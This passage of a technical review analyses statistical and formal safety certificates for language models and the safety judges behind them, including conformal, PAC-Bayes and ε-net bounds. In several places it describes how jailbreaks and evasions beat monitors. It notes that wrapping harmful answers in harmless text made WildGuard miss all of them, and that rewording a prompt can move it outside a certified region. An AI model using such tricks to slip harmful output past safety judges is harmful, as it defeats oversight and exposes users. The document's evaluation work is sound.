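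Even 50 unbiased results in 50 draws give a lower limit of only 92.9%, so no model could have scored better than "93–100%". Raising the limit to 99% would take 368 unbiased results in a row for each sentence. The averaging also makes the results look less precise than they are. If the draws for different sentences are independent, the 12,500 draws for one model and one population estimate the average over the 250 sentences to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

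The strength of this design is that a program draws the prompts at random, so nobody has to assume that a public collection resembles a random sample. The weakness is that users don't write their prompts this way. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the random-token population includes every jailbreak of the chosen length, discovered or not. But with 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, each string has a probability of about $10^{-450}$, so the certificate provides no evidence about any of those jailbreaks. The paper therefore describes its certificates as covering average-case behaviour.

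### Calibrating a decoder

A developer who wants a guarantee about real traffic has to collect prompts instead of generating them. *C-SafeGen* uses collected prompts with *conformal risk control*, a family of methods that use scores on a calibration sample to set a limit on the average score for later prompts. The score is the probability that a guardrail model assigns to an answer being unsafe. Since it can be any number between 0 and 1, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs yes-or-no results, doesn't apply directly.

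The developer fixes the model and its settings, generates answers to $N$ calibration prompts, and averages their scores to get $\hat R$. One of the paper's two bounds is the value $\hat r$ above $\hat R$ that solves

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R \,\|\, \hat r) = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The function kl measures how surprising an observed average $a$ would be if the true average were $b$. If every score is zero, the equation reduces to $\hat r = 1-\delta^{1/N}$, which is also the formula for tests with no failures. The other bound uses the binomial distribution at level $\delta/e$. The method takes the lower of the two bounds, which is valid because both inequalities limit the same probability.

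The theorem is false as printed because it applies to the risk of an individual answer. Suppose that one answer in ten scores 1, the worst possible score, the rest score 0, and the calibration average on 1,000 prompts is exactly 10%. With $\delta$ = 5%, the bound is about 12%. The printed theorem then implies that at most 5% of answers score above 12%, but 10% do. The proof uses the expected risk, and the theorem is correct if it is restated that way.

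A second theorem covers the choice of settings. The developer tests each candidate setting against a target, such as an average risk of 10%, and divides $\delta$ among the candidates, the usual correction for choosing from several. The proof treats the tests as independent, although they may share calibration data. The guarantee still holds, because the probability of any error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent.

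The settings belong to a decoder that checks the answer after each complete claim. If the guardrail flags a claim, the decoder deletes it and tries again. This doesn't produce the same mix of answers as discarding every unsafe answer and starting over, although *C-SafeGen* offers a faulty proof that it does. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with A and half with B, and that nine in ten continuations of A are unsafe but none of B's are. If the decoder discarded every unsafe answer and started over, about 9% of its answers would begin with A. Because it instead keeps A and rewrites only what follows, half of them still do. The risk bound still holds because it treats the decoder as a black box, so it doesn't depend on the mix of answers the decoder produces.

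In the experiments, two Llama 3.1 models answered requests with GCG suffixes attached. The requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests. The measured risk always stayed below the bound, and every setting certified for a 10% target met that target. The paper shows the bounds only in charts and doesn't state $N$ or $\delta$, so readers can't recompute the bounds.

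The bound applies to later use only if the calibration examples and the later ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. This requires the model, decoder settings, guardrail and mix of prompts to stay the same. If a tester splits AdvBench at random, a bound computed on one half applies to the other half, but not to prompts from a provider's users.

The attacks used for calibration also have to match those the system will face. *C-SafeGen* optimised its suffixes against the underlying model, but an attacker could optimise them against the model and its decoder together. This can make an attack far stronger, as it did for Chen and colleagues against the perplexity filter. Prompts from the stronger attack would form a different population, so a bound calibrated on the weaker attack wouldn't cover them.

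### Certifying a judge on its own training data

Both of these methods require the system to be fixed before the sample is drawn. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) drop this requirement in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They fine-tune a safety judge on labelled examples, then use the same examples to bound its error rate on new ones. The training error alone can't provide this bound, because a flexible enough judge can memorise its examples.

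The solution extends the correction for choosing among ten defences, which divides the permitted error probability equally. A *PAC-Bayes bound* instead divides the permitted error probability $\beta$ unevenly among all the judges that training could produce. In the version that Lamb and colleagues use, a judge whose description takes $K$ bits gets a fraction of about $2^{-K}$ of $\beta$. These fractions add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. The bounds for all possible judges then hold at once with probability at least $1-\beta$, so it doesn't matter how training picked the judge.

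The bound $\hat r$ on the judge's true error rate solves

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R \,\|\, \hat r) = \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n},$$

where $\hat R$ is its error rate on the $n$ training examples. (Lamb and colleagues compute the same value through a minimisation.) Apart from a small logarithmic term, this is the calibration formula with a charge of $K \ln 2$ for the length of the description, and more examples dilute the charge.

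The penalty for description length would make the guarantee useless for a whole language model, which takes billions of bits to describe. But it applies only to what training changed, as long as the developer chose the original model without looking at the sample. *LoRA*, the usual lightweight method of fine-tuning, freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adaptor. Even a small LoRA adaptor takes hundreds of thousands of bits, so Lamb and colleagues developed a far smaller kind, *LoRA-GT*. At its smallest, it learns one number for each layer of the model and rounds it to two bits. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety judge from Meta, has 32 layers, so the adaptor takes 64 bits for these numbers and 16 for a scale that all the layers share, a total of 80. If every layer had its own scale, the total would be 576.

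The next table applies the formula at 95% confidence to a judge that errs on 15% of its examples, leaving out a few bits of bookkeeping. The two-million-bit adaptor corresponds to a LoRA adaptor that the paper measured for Llama Guard 3 1B.

| Description of what training changed | Examples | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (judge fixed before the sample) | 792 | 18% |
| 80 bits | 792 | 32% |
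| 576 bits | 792 | 64% |
| 2 million bits | 792 | 100% |
| 80 bits | 300,567 | 15.8% |
| 2 million bits | 300,567 | 99.7% |

A bound of 100% is vacuous, and 99.7% is hardly better. The same pattern appeared when Lamb and colleagues adapted five judges, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four collections of labelled examples. The bounds for LoRA adaptors were vacuous in every case. The ranges below cover the five judges.

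| Collection | Training examples | Bound, LoRA-GT | Test errors, LoRA-GT | Test errors, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% | 8–12% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% | 11–12% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% | 14–15% |

In every pairing, the judge with the vacuous bound made fewer mistakes on new examples than the certified one, so a developer who chose by the bound would have got the less accurate judge. A vacuous bound means only that this method can't show that a judge is good, not that the judge is bad. The size of the original model had little effect on the bound. On Egida, the bound for the judge Qwen3Guard was 36.7% with 0.6 billion parameters and 36.0% with 8 billion.

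Coarse rounding doesn't always help. On the two small collections, LoRA-GT's average bounds were best with two bits per number. On the large ones, where the penalty per bit is tiny, four bits did better because the judge made fewer mistakes with less rounding.

Lamb and colleagues call the results practical for small data sets. The results are impressive as theory, because earlier bounds of this kind for language models needed far more data. But a guarantee that a judge errs on at most 38% of cases isn't much use to a provider, and an ordinary held-out test gives a tighter bound. The adapted Llama Guard 3 8B got 14.3% of the paper's 196 held-out Egida examples wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate from that test is about 19%, half the 38.2% that the PAC-Bayes certificate gives for the same judge.

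The paper's comparison is consistent with this. PAC-Bayes gave better bounds when the developer held back very few examples, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. Once the developer held back about 10% of the examples (79 on Egida), the ordinary bound was tighter on both small collections. On Aegis 2.0, holding back about 1% was enough. Lamb and colleagues reply that holding back examples leaves fewer for training, and that a test result doesn't show why a judge generalises. A developer who can spare 79 examples doesn't need the PAC-Bayes certificate, so the paper's explanation of why judges generalise is probably its more lasting contribution.

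The error rate also combines missed harm with false alarms. If 15% of answers are unsafe, a judge that calls every answer safe has an error rate of 15%, even though it misses every unsafe one. Jawad and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying the miss rate on malicious examples separately.

### A proof around each sampled input

A finite sample can support much more than a test score if each sampled input comes with a proof about the inputs near it. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) build a certificate for classifiers by drawing inputs at random and running a *local robustness oracle* on each one. The oracle is a procedure that determines whether any small change to the input would alter the classifier's decision.

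The sample has to be an *ε-net*, meaning it contains at least one point from every region of a given kind that has probability at least ε in the population. If the oracle finds no fragile input in such a sample, the fragile inputs make up less than ε of the population, since otherwise the sample would contain one. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) uses the same argument to bound the share of inputs on which an attacker could cause an error.

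This guarantee therefore leaves out up to a share ε of the inputs, and the user chooses ε. If ε is 0.1% and the user accepts a 1% chance that the sample misses a region of that size, 4,603 random inputs are enough for one fixed classifier. That number doesn't depend on how large the inputs are or how many labels there are, and Blohm and colleagues stress that their sample size doesn't either.

A claim about a whole family of classifiers takes more data. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* limits the probability that $m$ random inputs fail to form an ε-net to

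$$2\left(\frac{2em}{d}\right)^{d} 2^{-\varepsilon m/2},$$

where $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how varied the family's fragile regions can be. Even with $d = 1$, the same ε and the same 1% chance require about 51,500 inputs.

A guarantee of this kind always has to exclude some inputs. As *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out, any classifier that doesn't give every input the same label has inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary between labels, where a tiny change flips the decision. Excluding some inputs can raise the robustness level guaranteed for the rest. For networks with random inputs, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) shows that the level that holds for all but a share ε of inputs is at least as high as the worst-case level, and that the two are equal when ε is zero.

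Erase-and-check has the same structure, since its 92% is the share of requests for which a proof covers every short suffix. If the 520 requests had been a random sample of the harmful requests a provider receives, and the filter had flagged 478 of them, the provider could claim with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of such requests lack the guarantee, a claim that no score on a list of attacks could support.

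Much of the difficulty is in obtaining an oracle that can tell whether a given input is open to attack. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies testers who can only query a classifier for labels. It shows that in favourable cases they can estimate the share of inputs open to attack to within ε, using a limited number of queries and a sample whose size grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In other cases no such procedure exists. For prompts, the available oracles are the proofs about a few edits, so an estimate based on sampled prompts would cover rewording only as far as those proofs do.

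### A true average and an attack that always works

In a hypothetical population, 0.1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. The developer draws 10,000 prompts at random and sees ten failures, the expected number. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.17%, so the developer correctly announces, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.2% of prompts produce a harmful answer.

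An attacker who has one of the bad prompts gets a harmful answer every time. Finding one by drawing prompts at random would take 1,000 attempts on average. The attacker can succeed if even one such prompt exists, and the guarantee still holds because it limits only the share of prompts that work.

With a larger sample of a million prompts and 1,000 failures, the bound would fall to about 0.105%, but the attacker would still succeed every time. The developer could block the ten prompts found in testing, but in a large population those would be a small fraction of the bad ones. An ε-net with ε = 0.2% has the same limitation, because the bad prompts together make up less than 0.2% of the population, so the net isn't guaranteed to include any of them.

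### Where averages are the right measure

Most users aren't trying to find a prompt that fails, so the expected number of harmful answers they receive is the number of prompts they send multiplied by the average failure rate, regardless of which prompts fail. A provider needs this number, which no worst-case certificate supplies, to decide how many moderators to hire or whether the product is fit for release.

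Chaudhary and colleagues also argue that a worst-case certificate for bias would be pointless, because some prompt will always draw a biased answer from a language model. Every model would fail, so only the probability of a biased answer can distinguish between models. This argument is persuasive for bias, where the harm grows with the number of biased answers, but much less so for instructions to build a weapon, where a single answer to the wrong person may cause most of the harm.

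Averages are also useful for comparing models. On the altered jailbreaks, the intervals for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are so far apart that sampling error can't explain the difference, so a buyer choosing between them learns something useful without knowing the worst case for either. Chaudhary and colleagues recommend their certificates for this purpose, and say that producing one takes only a minute or two if the model responds reasonably quickly.

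The ranking of models still depends on the population. Mistral 7B came last in the table on sentences about professions, but on a second collection, of racial stereotypes, its average interval with altered jailbreaks was 85–99%, above Gemini's 73–93% and GPT-3.5's 66–88%. Even a buyer who only needs a ranking therefore needs a population that resembles the intended use.

### When the population changes

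If someone posts one of the bad prompts online and copies of it come to make up 1% of the traffic, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, more than five times the announced limit. The model hasn't changed and the statistics were sound, but the guarantee applied only to the earlier population of prompts.

*C-SafeGen* acknowledges that new kinds of queries and attacks may compromise its bound. Lamb and colleagues' certificate assumes that the supervised model, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts all stay fixed. The population may contain jailbreaks and long conversations, as long as later use contains them in the same proportions. The guarantee can fail even when later use covers only part of the population. The Egida answers come from ten different models, and the certificate for the mixture doesn't transfer to any one of them. If each model supplied a tenth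 of the answers, a judge could be wrong about every answer from one model and still have an overall error rate of 36%.

The simplest correction allows for the worst. If at most a share $s$ of later prompts comes from somewhere new, and the rest follow the old population with a failure rate of at most $r$, the new rate is at most

$$(1-s)\,r + s.$$

With $r$ = 0.2% and $s$ = 1%, this gives 1.2%, which is above the true 1.1%. The developer has to know $s$ but nothing about the new prompts themselves. The limit soon becomes useless as $s$ grows.

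*Importance weighting* gives a more precise estimate when only the proportions of different kinds of prompts change. It multiplies each calibration result by the ratio of the prompt's new frequency to its old one. Suppose a medical chatbot fails on 1% of questions about doses and 0.1% of other questions, and dose questions rise from 10% to 30% of the traffic. Each dose question in the calibration sample now counts three times as much, and each other question 0.78 times as much. The average failure rate rises from 0.19% to 0.37%. The developer can calculate this without labelling any new answers, although the bound becomes less precise because fewer examples carry most of the weight.

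The method can't account for prompts that have no counterpart in the old sample, such as a newly invented jailbreak, because there is nothing to reweight. It also doesn't help if the dose questions themselves become harder.

Lamb and colleagues recommend computing a new certificate. If the judge stays the same, this takes one pass over a freshly labelled sample from the new population. The developer would also get a better bound, because the bound needs no term for the judge's description when the judge was fixed before the sample was drawn. *C-SafeGen* lists certificates that adapt during use as future work.

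Certifying a failure rate below 0.2% at 95% confidence takes 1,497 random prompts without a failure. A developer who renews this certificate every week should expect up to two or three false certificates a year. To have 95% confidence that all 52 are correct, the developer would need about 3,470 prompts each week, again without a failure. Each certificate would also describe only the week its sample came from, so a jailbreak that spread the day after sampling would go unnoticed until the next sample.

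## How harm is defined and detected inside a certificate

Renewing a certificate every week keeps the prompts up to date, but someone or something still has to label each answer. "Harm" has no mathematical definition, so every proof and every count uses a stand-in for it. The certificates covered so far use these:

| Stand-in for harm | Where researchers used it | A mistake it allows |
|---|---|---|
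| No stock refusal phrase in the answer | SmoothLLM's tests | Counting a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a jailbreak |
| A word from a forbidden list | The search through the tree of answers | Passing instructions that avoid the listed words |
| A classifier's label | Erase-and-check's filter, *C-SafeGen*'s decoder | Misreading text unlike the training data |
| A region of a classifier's internal activations | The boxes of Kezins and colleagues | Leaving out harm unlike the examples |

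Human labels are also a proxy for harm. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated answers from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count. Someone who worries only about usable instructions would need different labels for the same answers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that no universal definition of harm exists to settle such differences.

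### The arithmetic of missed harm

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 answers at random and the judge flags none of them. The formula for zero failures then puts the rate of *flagged* answers below 0.030% with 95% confidence. To get from there to harmful answers, let $p$ be the rate of harmful answers and $s$ the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful answers that it flags. Harmful answers with a flag make up a share $sp$ of all answers, so

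$$p \;\le\; \frac{0.030\%}{s}.$$

If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, $s = 0.8$ and the bound rises to about 0.037%. Even if it misses half, the bound is 0.060%, only twice what it would be for a judge that misses none.

The developer also has to estimate $s$. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the bound for this estimate and the one on flagged answers gives each bound 97.5% confidence. If the judge misses 10 out of 50 randomly drawn harmful answers, its true miss rate could be as high as 33.7%, by a Clopper–Pearson bound. Together, the two bounds limit $p$ to 0.056%, which is nearly twice the original figure but still small.

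The correction fails when the judge's misses are concentrated in one kind of answer. For example, a judge might catch every harmful answer in plain prose but only 1% of those written as fiction. If it flags none of 10,000 answers, that limits harmful fiction to 3% of all answers. If it catches no harmful fiction at all, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. A judge with an overall sensitivity of 80% could still miss all harmful fiction if fiction made up a fifth of the harmful answers used to measure that sensitivity.

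False alarms make an upper bound on harm looser but leave it valid. They can invalidate a lower bound, such as the one from the tree search, and they inflate reported attack success rates.

### How often judges err

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. They repeated the test with the answers rewritten as stories by a language model and, separately, with harmless text added before and after each answer. The table gives the share of harmful answers each judge missed.

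| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Wrapped in harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The rewriting hardly affected human judgment, as a person who labelled the stories afresh agreed with the original labels every time. The low figures are imprecise. WildGuard's 2%, for example, is one miss in 50, and its true rate could be about 9%. But WildGuard called all 100 wrapped answers safe, which sampling error can't explain. If a jailbreak made a chatbot wrap every answer this way, the chatbot could give 10,000 harmful answers in a row and still get the 0.030% bound. The HarmBench classifier worked on this wrapper, but when Eiras and colleagues appended a much longer harmless text, it missed 94% of the harmful answers.

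*A Coin Flip for Safety* mostly measures the opposite error, in which a judge flags harmless answers as harmful. The researchers attacked four models, scored the results with a judge called StrongREJECT, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the answers the judge flagged. By the paper's counts, people found 5,205 of these harmless, or 78%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that harmless ratings were the most common and harmful ones the rarest, which fits the counts.) Four other judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this set, were right only slightly more than half the time.

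The title's comparison with a coin flip overstates how unreliable judges are in general. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the set as harmful, so the set lacked the obvious refusals that judges label easily, and its harmless answers were unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. The set also excludes any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show how many there were.

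The result matters most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks tested, can try up to 10,000 altered versions of one request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers produce ten false alarms on average, and the attack is almost certainly counted as a success. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

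Adding more judges removes only the errors that judges make separately. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A rule that four of five judges must agree, like the one in the red-team study of Fable 5, does not remove these shared errors.

Beyer and colleagues show how these errors distort comparisons. They ran two judges over 5,269,564 generated answers and found that the results differed by up to 25% depending on the attack and up to 24% depending on the model. In a comparison of two models, the automatic labels made one look clearly safer, with a p-value of about 0.004 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally safe). With human labels the p-value was 0.38, which is little evidence of a difference.

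### Carrying the judge's errors into the bound

If a judge's error rates are known, a developer can allow for them. Let $f$ be the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. To certify that fewer than a share $\alpha$ of answers are harmful, *Noisy but Valid* converts $\alpha$ into a limit on flagged answers:

$$\alpha' = f + (s-f)\,\alpha.$$

With $s$ = 90%, $f$ = 10% and a target of 5%, the limit on the flagged rate is 14%. The method then lowers this limit to allow for sampling error in the flagged rate and in the estimates of $s$ and $f$. With 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, the limit drops to 7.3%. Even a model that never does harm would normally fail, because about 10% of its answers would still be flagged. With 1,000 harmless examples instead of 50, the limit is 12.4%, and a model with a harm rate of 2% would usually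 pass. In this example, an imperfect judge makes the test harder to pass mainly because its false alarm rate isn't known precisely.

*Noisy but Valid* claims that its guarantee holds for finite samples, but the printed limit uses a normal approximation with estimated variances. If the judge makes no mistakes on the calibration set, both calibration variances are estimated as zero, and the limit no longer allows for uncertainty about the judge, however small the set. Clopper–Pearson bounds on $s$ and $f$ would avoid this.

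Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the same relation for the harm rate. If the judge flags a share $q$ of all answers, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers, catches 90% of harmful ones ($s$), and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones ($f$). The corrected harm rate is then 1.2%. But if the 5% was estimated from 10 false alarms on 200 harmless examples, the true $f$ could be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.0%, and the harm rate could be between zero and about 4%.

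Lee and colleagues also ask when this correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to judge the answers directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough. The requirement is stricter when harm is rare. By their formula, at a harm rate of 1%, a judge equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers must be right more than 99% of the time for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone.

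Both methods assume that $s$ and $f$ are the same for the calibration examples and for the answers under test. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error when they aren't. If the true values on the new answers are $s^*$ and $f^*$, the corrected estimate is off by

$$\frac{p\,(s^*-s) + (1-p)\,(f^*-f)}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a judge flagged $s$ = 80% of harmful answers and $f$ = 5% of harmless ones during calibration, but catches only 40% of the harmful answers from a new model. If 10% of that model's answers are harmful, the corrected estimate is 4.7%. Collecting more answers would narrow the confidence interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

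Ameur and colleagues study whether software agents complete tasks, rather than whether answers are harmful, but the same algebra applies to both. They cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest records of agents' work and 18–48% among the longest.

Safety training can cause the same problem. Suppose the judge catches 80 out of 100 kinds of harmful answer, and the developer trains the model until the judge stops flagging anything. This removes those 80 kinds and leaves the other 20. The judge's sensitivity to the remaining harm is zero, even though the 80% measured before training was accurate. Dividing 0.030% by 0.8 would then not give a valid bound on the remaining harm.

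Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits, in which each answer has a known probability of being labeled by a person. If people check one answer in ten, each change they make to the automatic judge's label counts ten times. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. In a partly simulated test with four agents, the ordinary correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, while the audited estimates were wrong by less than 0.3 points on average.

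When harm is rare, a human audit gives a looser bound than the judge does. If people check 1,000 of the 10,000 unflagged answers and find no harm, the upper bound is 0.30%, ten times the judge's figure. But this bound also covers stories and wrapped answers, as long as the human labels are right. Beyer and colleagues propose checking fewer answers, perhaps 100 by hand for every new attack or defence. If all 100 are harmless, the upper bound is 3%. A sample of that size is large enough to expose a failure like WildGuard's but far too small to confirm a rate of 0.03%.

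### Drawing a region around harm

Kezins and colleagues try to replace sampling with a proof that a guardrail classifier flags every prompt in some meaningful class of harmful ones. They faced two problems. Token distance does not match difference in meaning, and existing proof methods, which bound a network's output layer by layer, accumulate so much approximation error in a deep language model that the final bound is useless.

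They avoid both by checking only the last layer. By that point the classifier has turned the prompt into a list of numbers $x$, in which prompts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The last layer computes a score between 0 and 1,

$$f(x) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Now take a box that allows each number $x_i$ to lie anywhere between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Because $\sigma$ always increases, the lowest score in the box occurs where the sum $w \cdot x + b$ is lowest. Each number contributes to that sum separately, so the lowest sum uses $l_i$ wherever the weight is positive and $u_i$ wherever it is negative:

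$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1, there is no constant term, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second, the lowest-scoring corner is (1, 1). Its weighted sum is 1 and its score is 0.73, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.48 and fails at 0.80. The representations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so a box has $2^{4096}$ corners, but the formula gives the lowest-scoring one without checking the others.

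Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, then built the boxes from 10,000 toxic examples in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They rotated the axes to fit the box closely around the examples and rotated the weights to match, which leaves the scores unchanged. They also clustered the examples and drew a box around each cluster. Both arrangements failed for all three classifiers at the usual threshold, which balances misses against false alarms. They also failed at a lower threshold set to catch all 100 toxic prompts in a test set.

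### What a failed or passed box means

A box can fail even if the classifier correctly classifies every example inside it. Suppose both weights are 1 and the examples lie at (1, 3) and (3, 1), so each has a sum of 4. The box around them also contains the corner (1, 1), where the sum is only 2, although no example lies near it. With thousands of dimensions, the worst corner combines the least toxic value found in each direction, and perhaps no prompt produces that combination. Kezins and colleagues can't turn the failing point back into text, so the geometric result alone doesn't identify any toxic prompt that the classifier misses.

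The paper has better evidence of these misses elsewhere, from an ordinary test of the classifiers on the 10,000 examples. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below even the lower thresholds. The single box contains every example by construction, so these scores are enough to show that it fails, without computing any corner. The smaller boxes are less clear-cut, because the clustering method can leave outlying examples out of every cluster.

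Even these misses depend on what counts as harm. One printed example pairs a list of sexist generalisations with a rambling reply about news articles. The data set labels it harmful, but a judge who read only the reply probably wouldn't.

A passing box would have been informative because it would cover infinitely many points instead of 10,000, but it would cover only harm that resembles the examples. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate does not cover harms missing from their examples, such as help with weapons or self-harm. Even within ToxiGen, the single box they built for Llama from 9,900 examples contained only 23% of the 100 others they tried. The check also applies only to the representation that the rest of the network produces, so an attacker can evade the certificate by rewording a toxic prompt until its representation falls outside the box.

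The probabilistic version replaces the boxes with a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fitted to the examples. The last layer turns each of these into a normal distribution of sums, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_z$, and the share above the threshold is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \mu}{\sigma_z}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The certified coverage is the weighted average of these shares. The table compares it with the share of toxic prompts flagged in the test set of 100.

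| Classifier | Usual threshold | Fitted coverage | Test prompts flagged | Fitted coverage, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 100% |

The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but nobody has shown that toxic prompts follow that distribution. For BERT, the fitted and test results differ by 31 percentage points. Llama's threshold is the lowest score among the 100 test prompts, so its perfect test score isn't an independent check. BERT's 100% must be rounded, because a normal distribution always has some share below any threshold. One known toxic example also scored below BERT's threshold.

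The shape of the fit can change the coverage considerably. Llama's representations have too many dimensions for a full fit to 10,000 examples, so Kezins and colleagues ignored the correlations between dimensions. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and their average sum is 1 above the threshold. Coverage is 76% if the features are independent, 69% if they rise and fall together, and 100% if they cancel out. A fit that ignores correlations gives 76% in every case.

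A simple count of how many of the 10,000 examples each classifier flags would not require a fitted distribution. With a fresh random sample of toxic prompts, the Clopper–Pearson bound would turn that count into a guarantee.

### The case for a precise stand-in

Certifying "harm" directly would still not help, because nobody could check the claim. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is harmful may disagree about the chatbot or about what "harmful" means. A forbidden list or a box of activations fixes the meaning, and anyone with the same model can rerun the calculation. This precision made it possible to show that the boxes failed, whereas a vaguer claim that the classifiers "recognise toxicity" would not have been refuted. Beyer and colleagues discuss the view that increasingly precise criteria are the practical way forward for safety evaluation.

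This is a good argument for using stand-ins, but it works only if the published claim specifies which stand-in was used. Suppose a developer certifies that a particular version of WildGuard flags fewer than 0.03% of a chatbot's answers. A critic can surround a harmful answer with harmless paragraphs, run the same version of WildGuard on it, and show within minutes what the claim leaves out. If the developer shortens the claim to "fewer than 0.03% of answers are harmful", the critic first has to find out which judge produced the number.

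## Whether a certificate makes a deployed system secure

A safety claim can specify its judge, inputs and confidence level without showing that the product is secure. Security depends on everything an attacker might try against the running system, whereas most certificates cover one decision by one component. In their position paper warning of "security theater", Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates for image classifiers do not yet provide security. Some of their objections apply more strongly to a filter that decides whether to refuse a prompt, while others hardly apply.

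### Certified and wrong

Cullen and colleagues point out that the certified radius is only a distance within which the classifier's decision doesn't change, and that decision may be wrong to begin with. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the classifier can certify the wrong label. The radius therefore doesn't guarantee that no attack exists within it, though researchers often say it does.

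Their example is a classifier that ignores its input. Whatever picture it receives, 75% of its votes go to the same label. For images with random noise of size $\sigma$, the usual formula for the radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 75% and 25%, the radius is $0.67\sigma$ for every picture, including any that an attacker has altered. If there are ten equally common labels, this classifier is right 10% of the time.

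Certified accuracy would expose the problem, because it counts only correct decisions and this classifier would score 10%. Researchers can compute that score because they know the true labels. A running system doesn't have them, so it can attach a radius to a decision but can't check whether the decision is correct.

The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose someone rewords the explosives request in 50 tokens, and 99% of all possible votes in the deletion scheme are for "harmless". If each vote is based on five tokens, this majority is enough to certify the wrong decision against six edits. A filter's most confident decisions get the largest certified radii, even when they are wrong.

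Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove what looks like the opposite. (The $\ell_p$ refers to the standard ways of measuring the size of a change to an input.) They consider a system that answers only if it can certify that every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the one it received gets the same label, and otherwise abstains. They prove that no input the system answers is an adversarial example. If an attacker moved the input by at most $\varepsilon$, the original is within $\varepsilon$ of the input the system received, so the certificate guarantees that both get the same label.

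The two papers agree once we account for the attacker's limit. Suppose prompts lie on a line, a filter labels those below 0 harmful and those above 0 harmless, and the limit $\varepsilon$ is 1. A harmful request starts at −0.5. An attacker who moves it by 1 reaches 0.5, which is too close to the boundary to certify, so the system abstains. An attacker who moves it by 2 reaches 1.5, and the system certifies it as harmless. The theorem covers only attackers who stay within the limit, but a chatbot's users can type anything.

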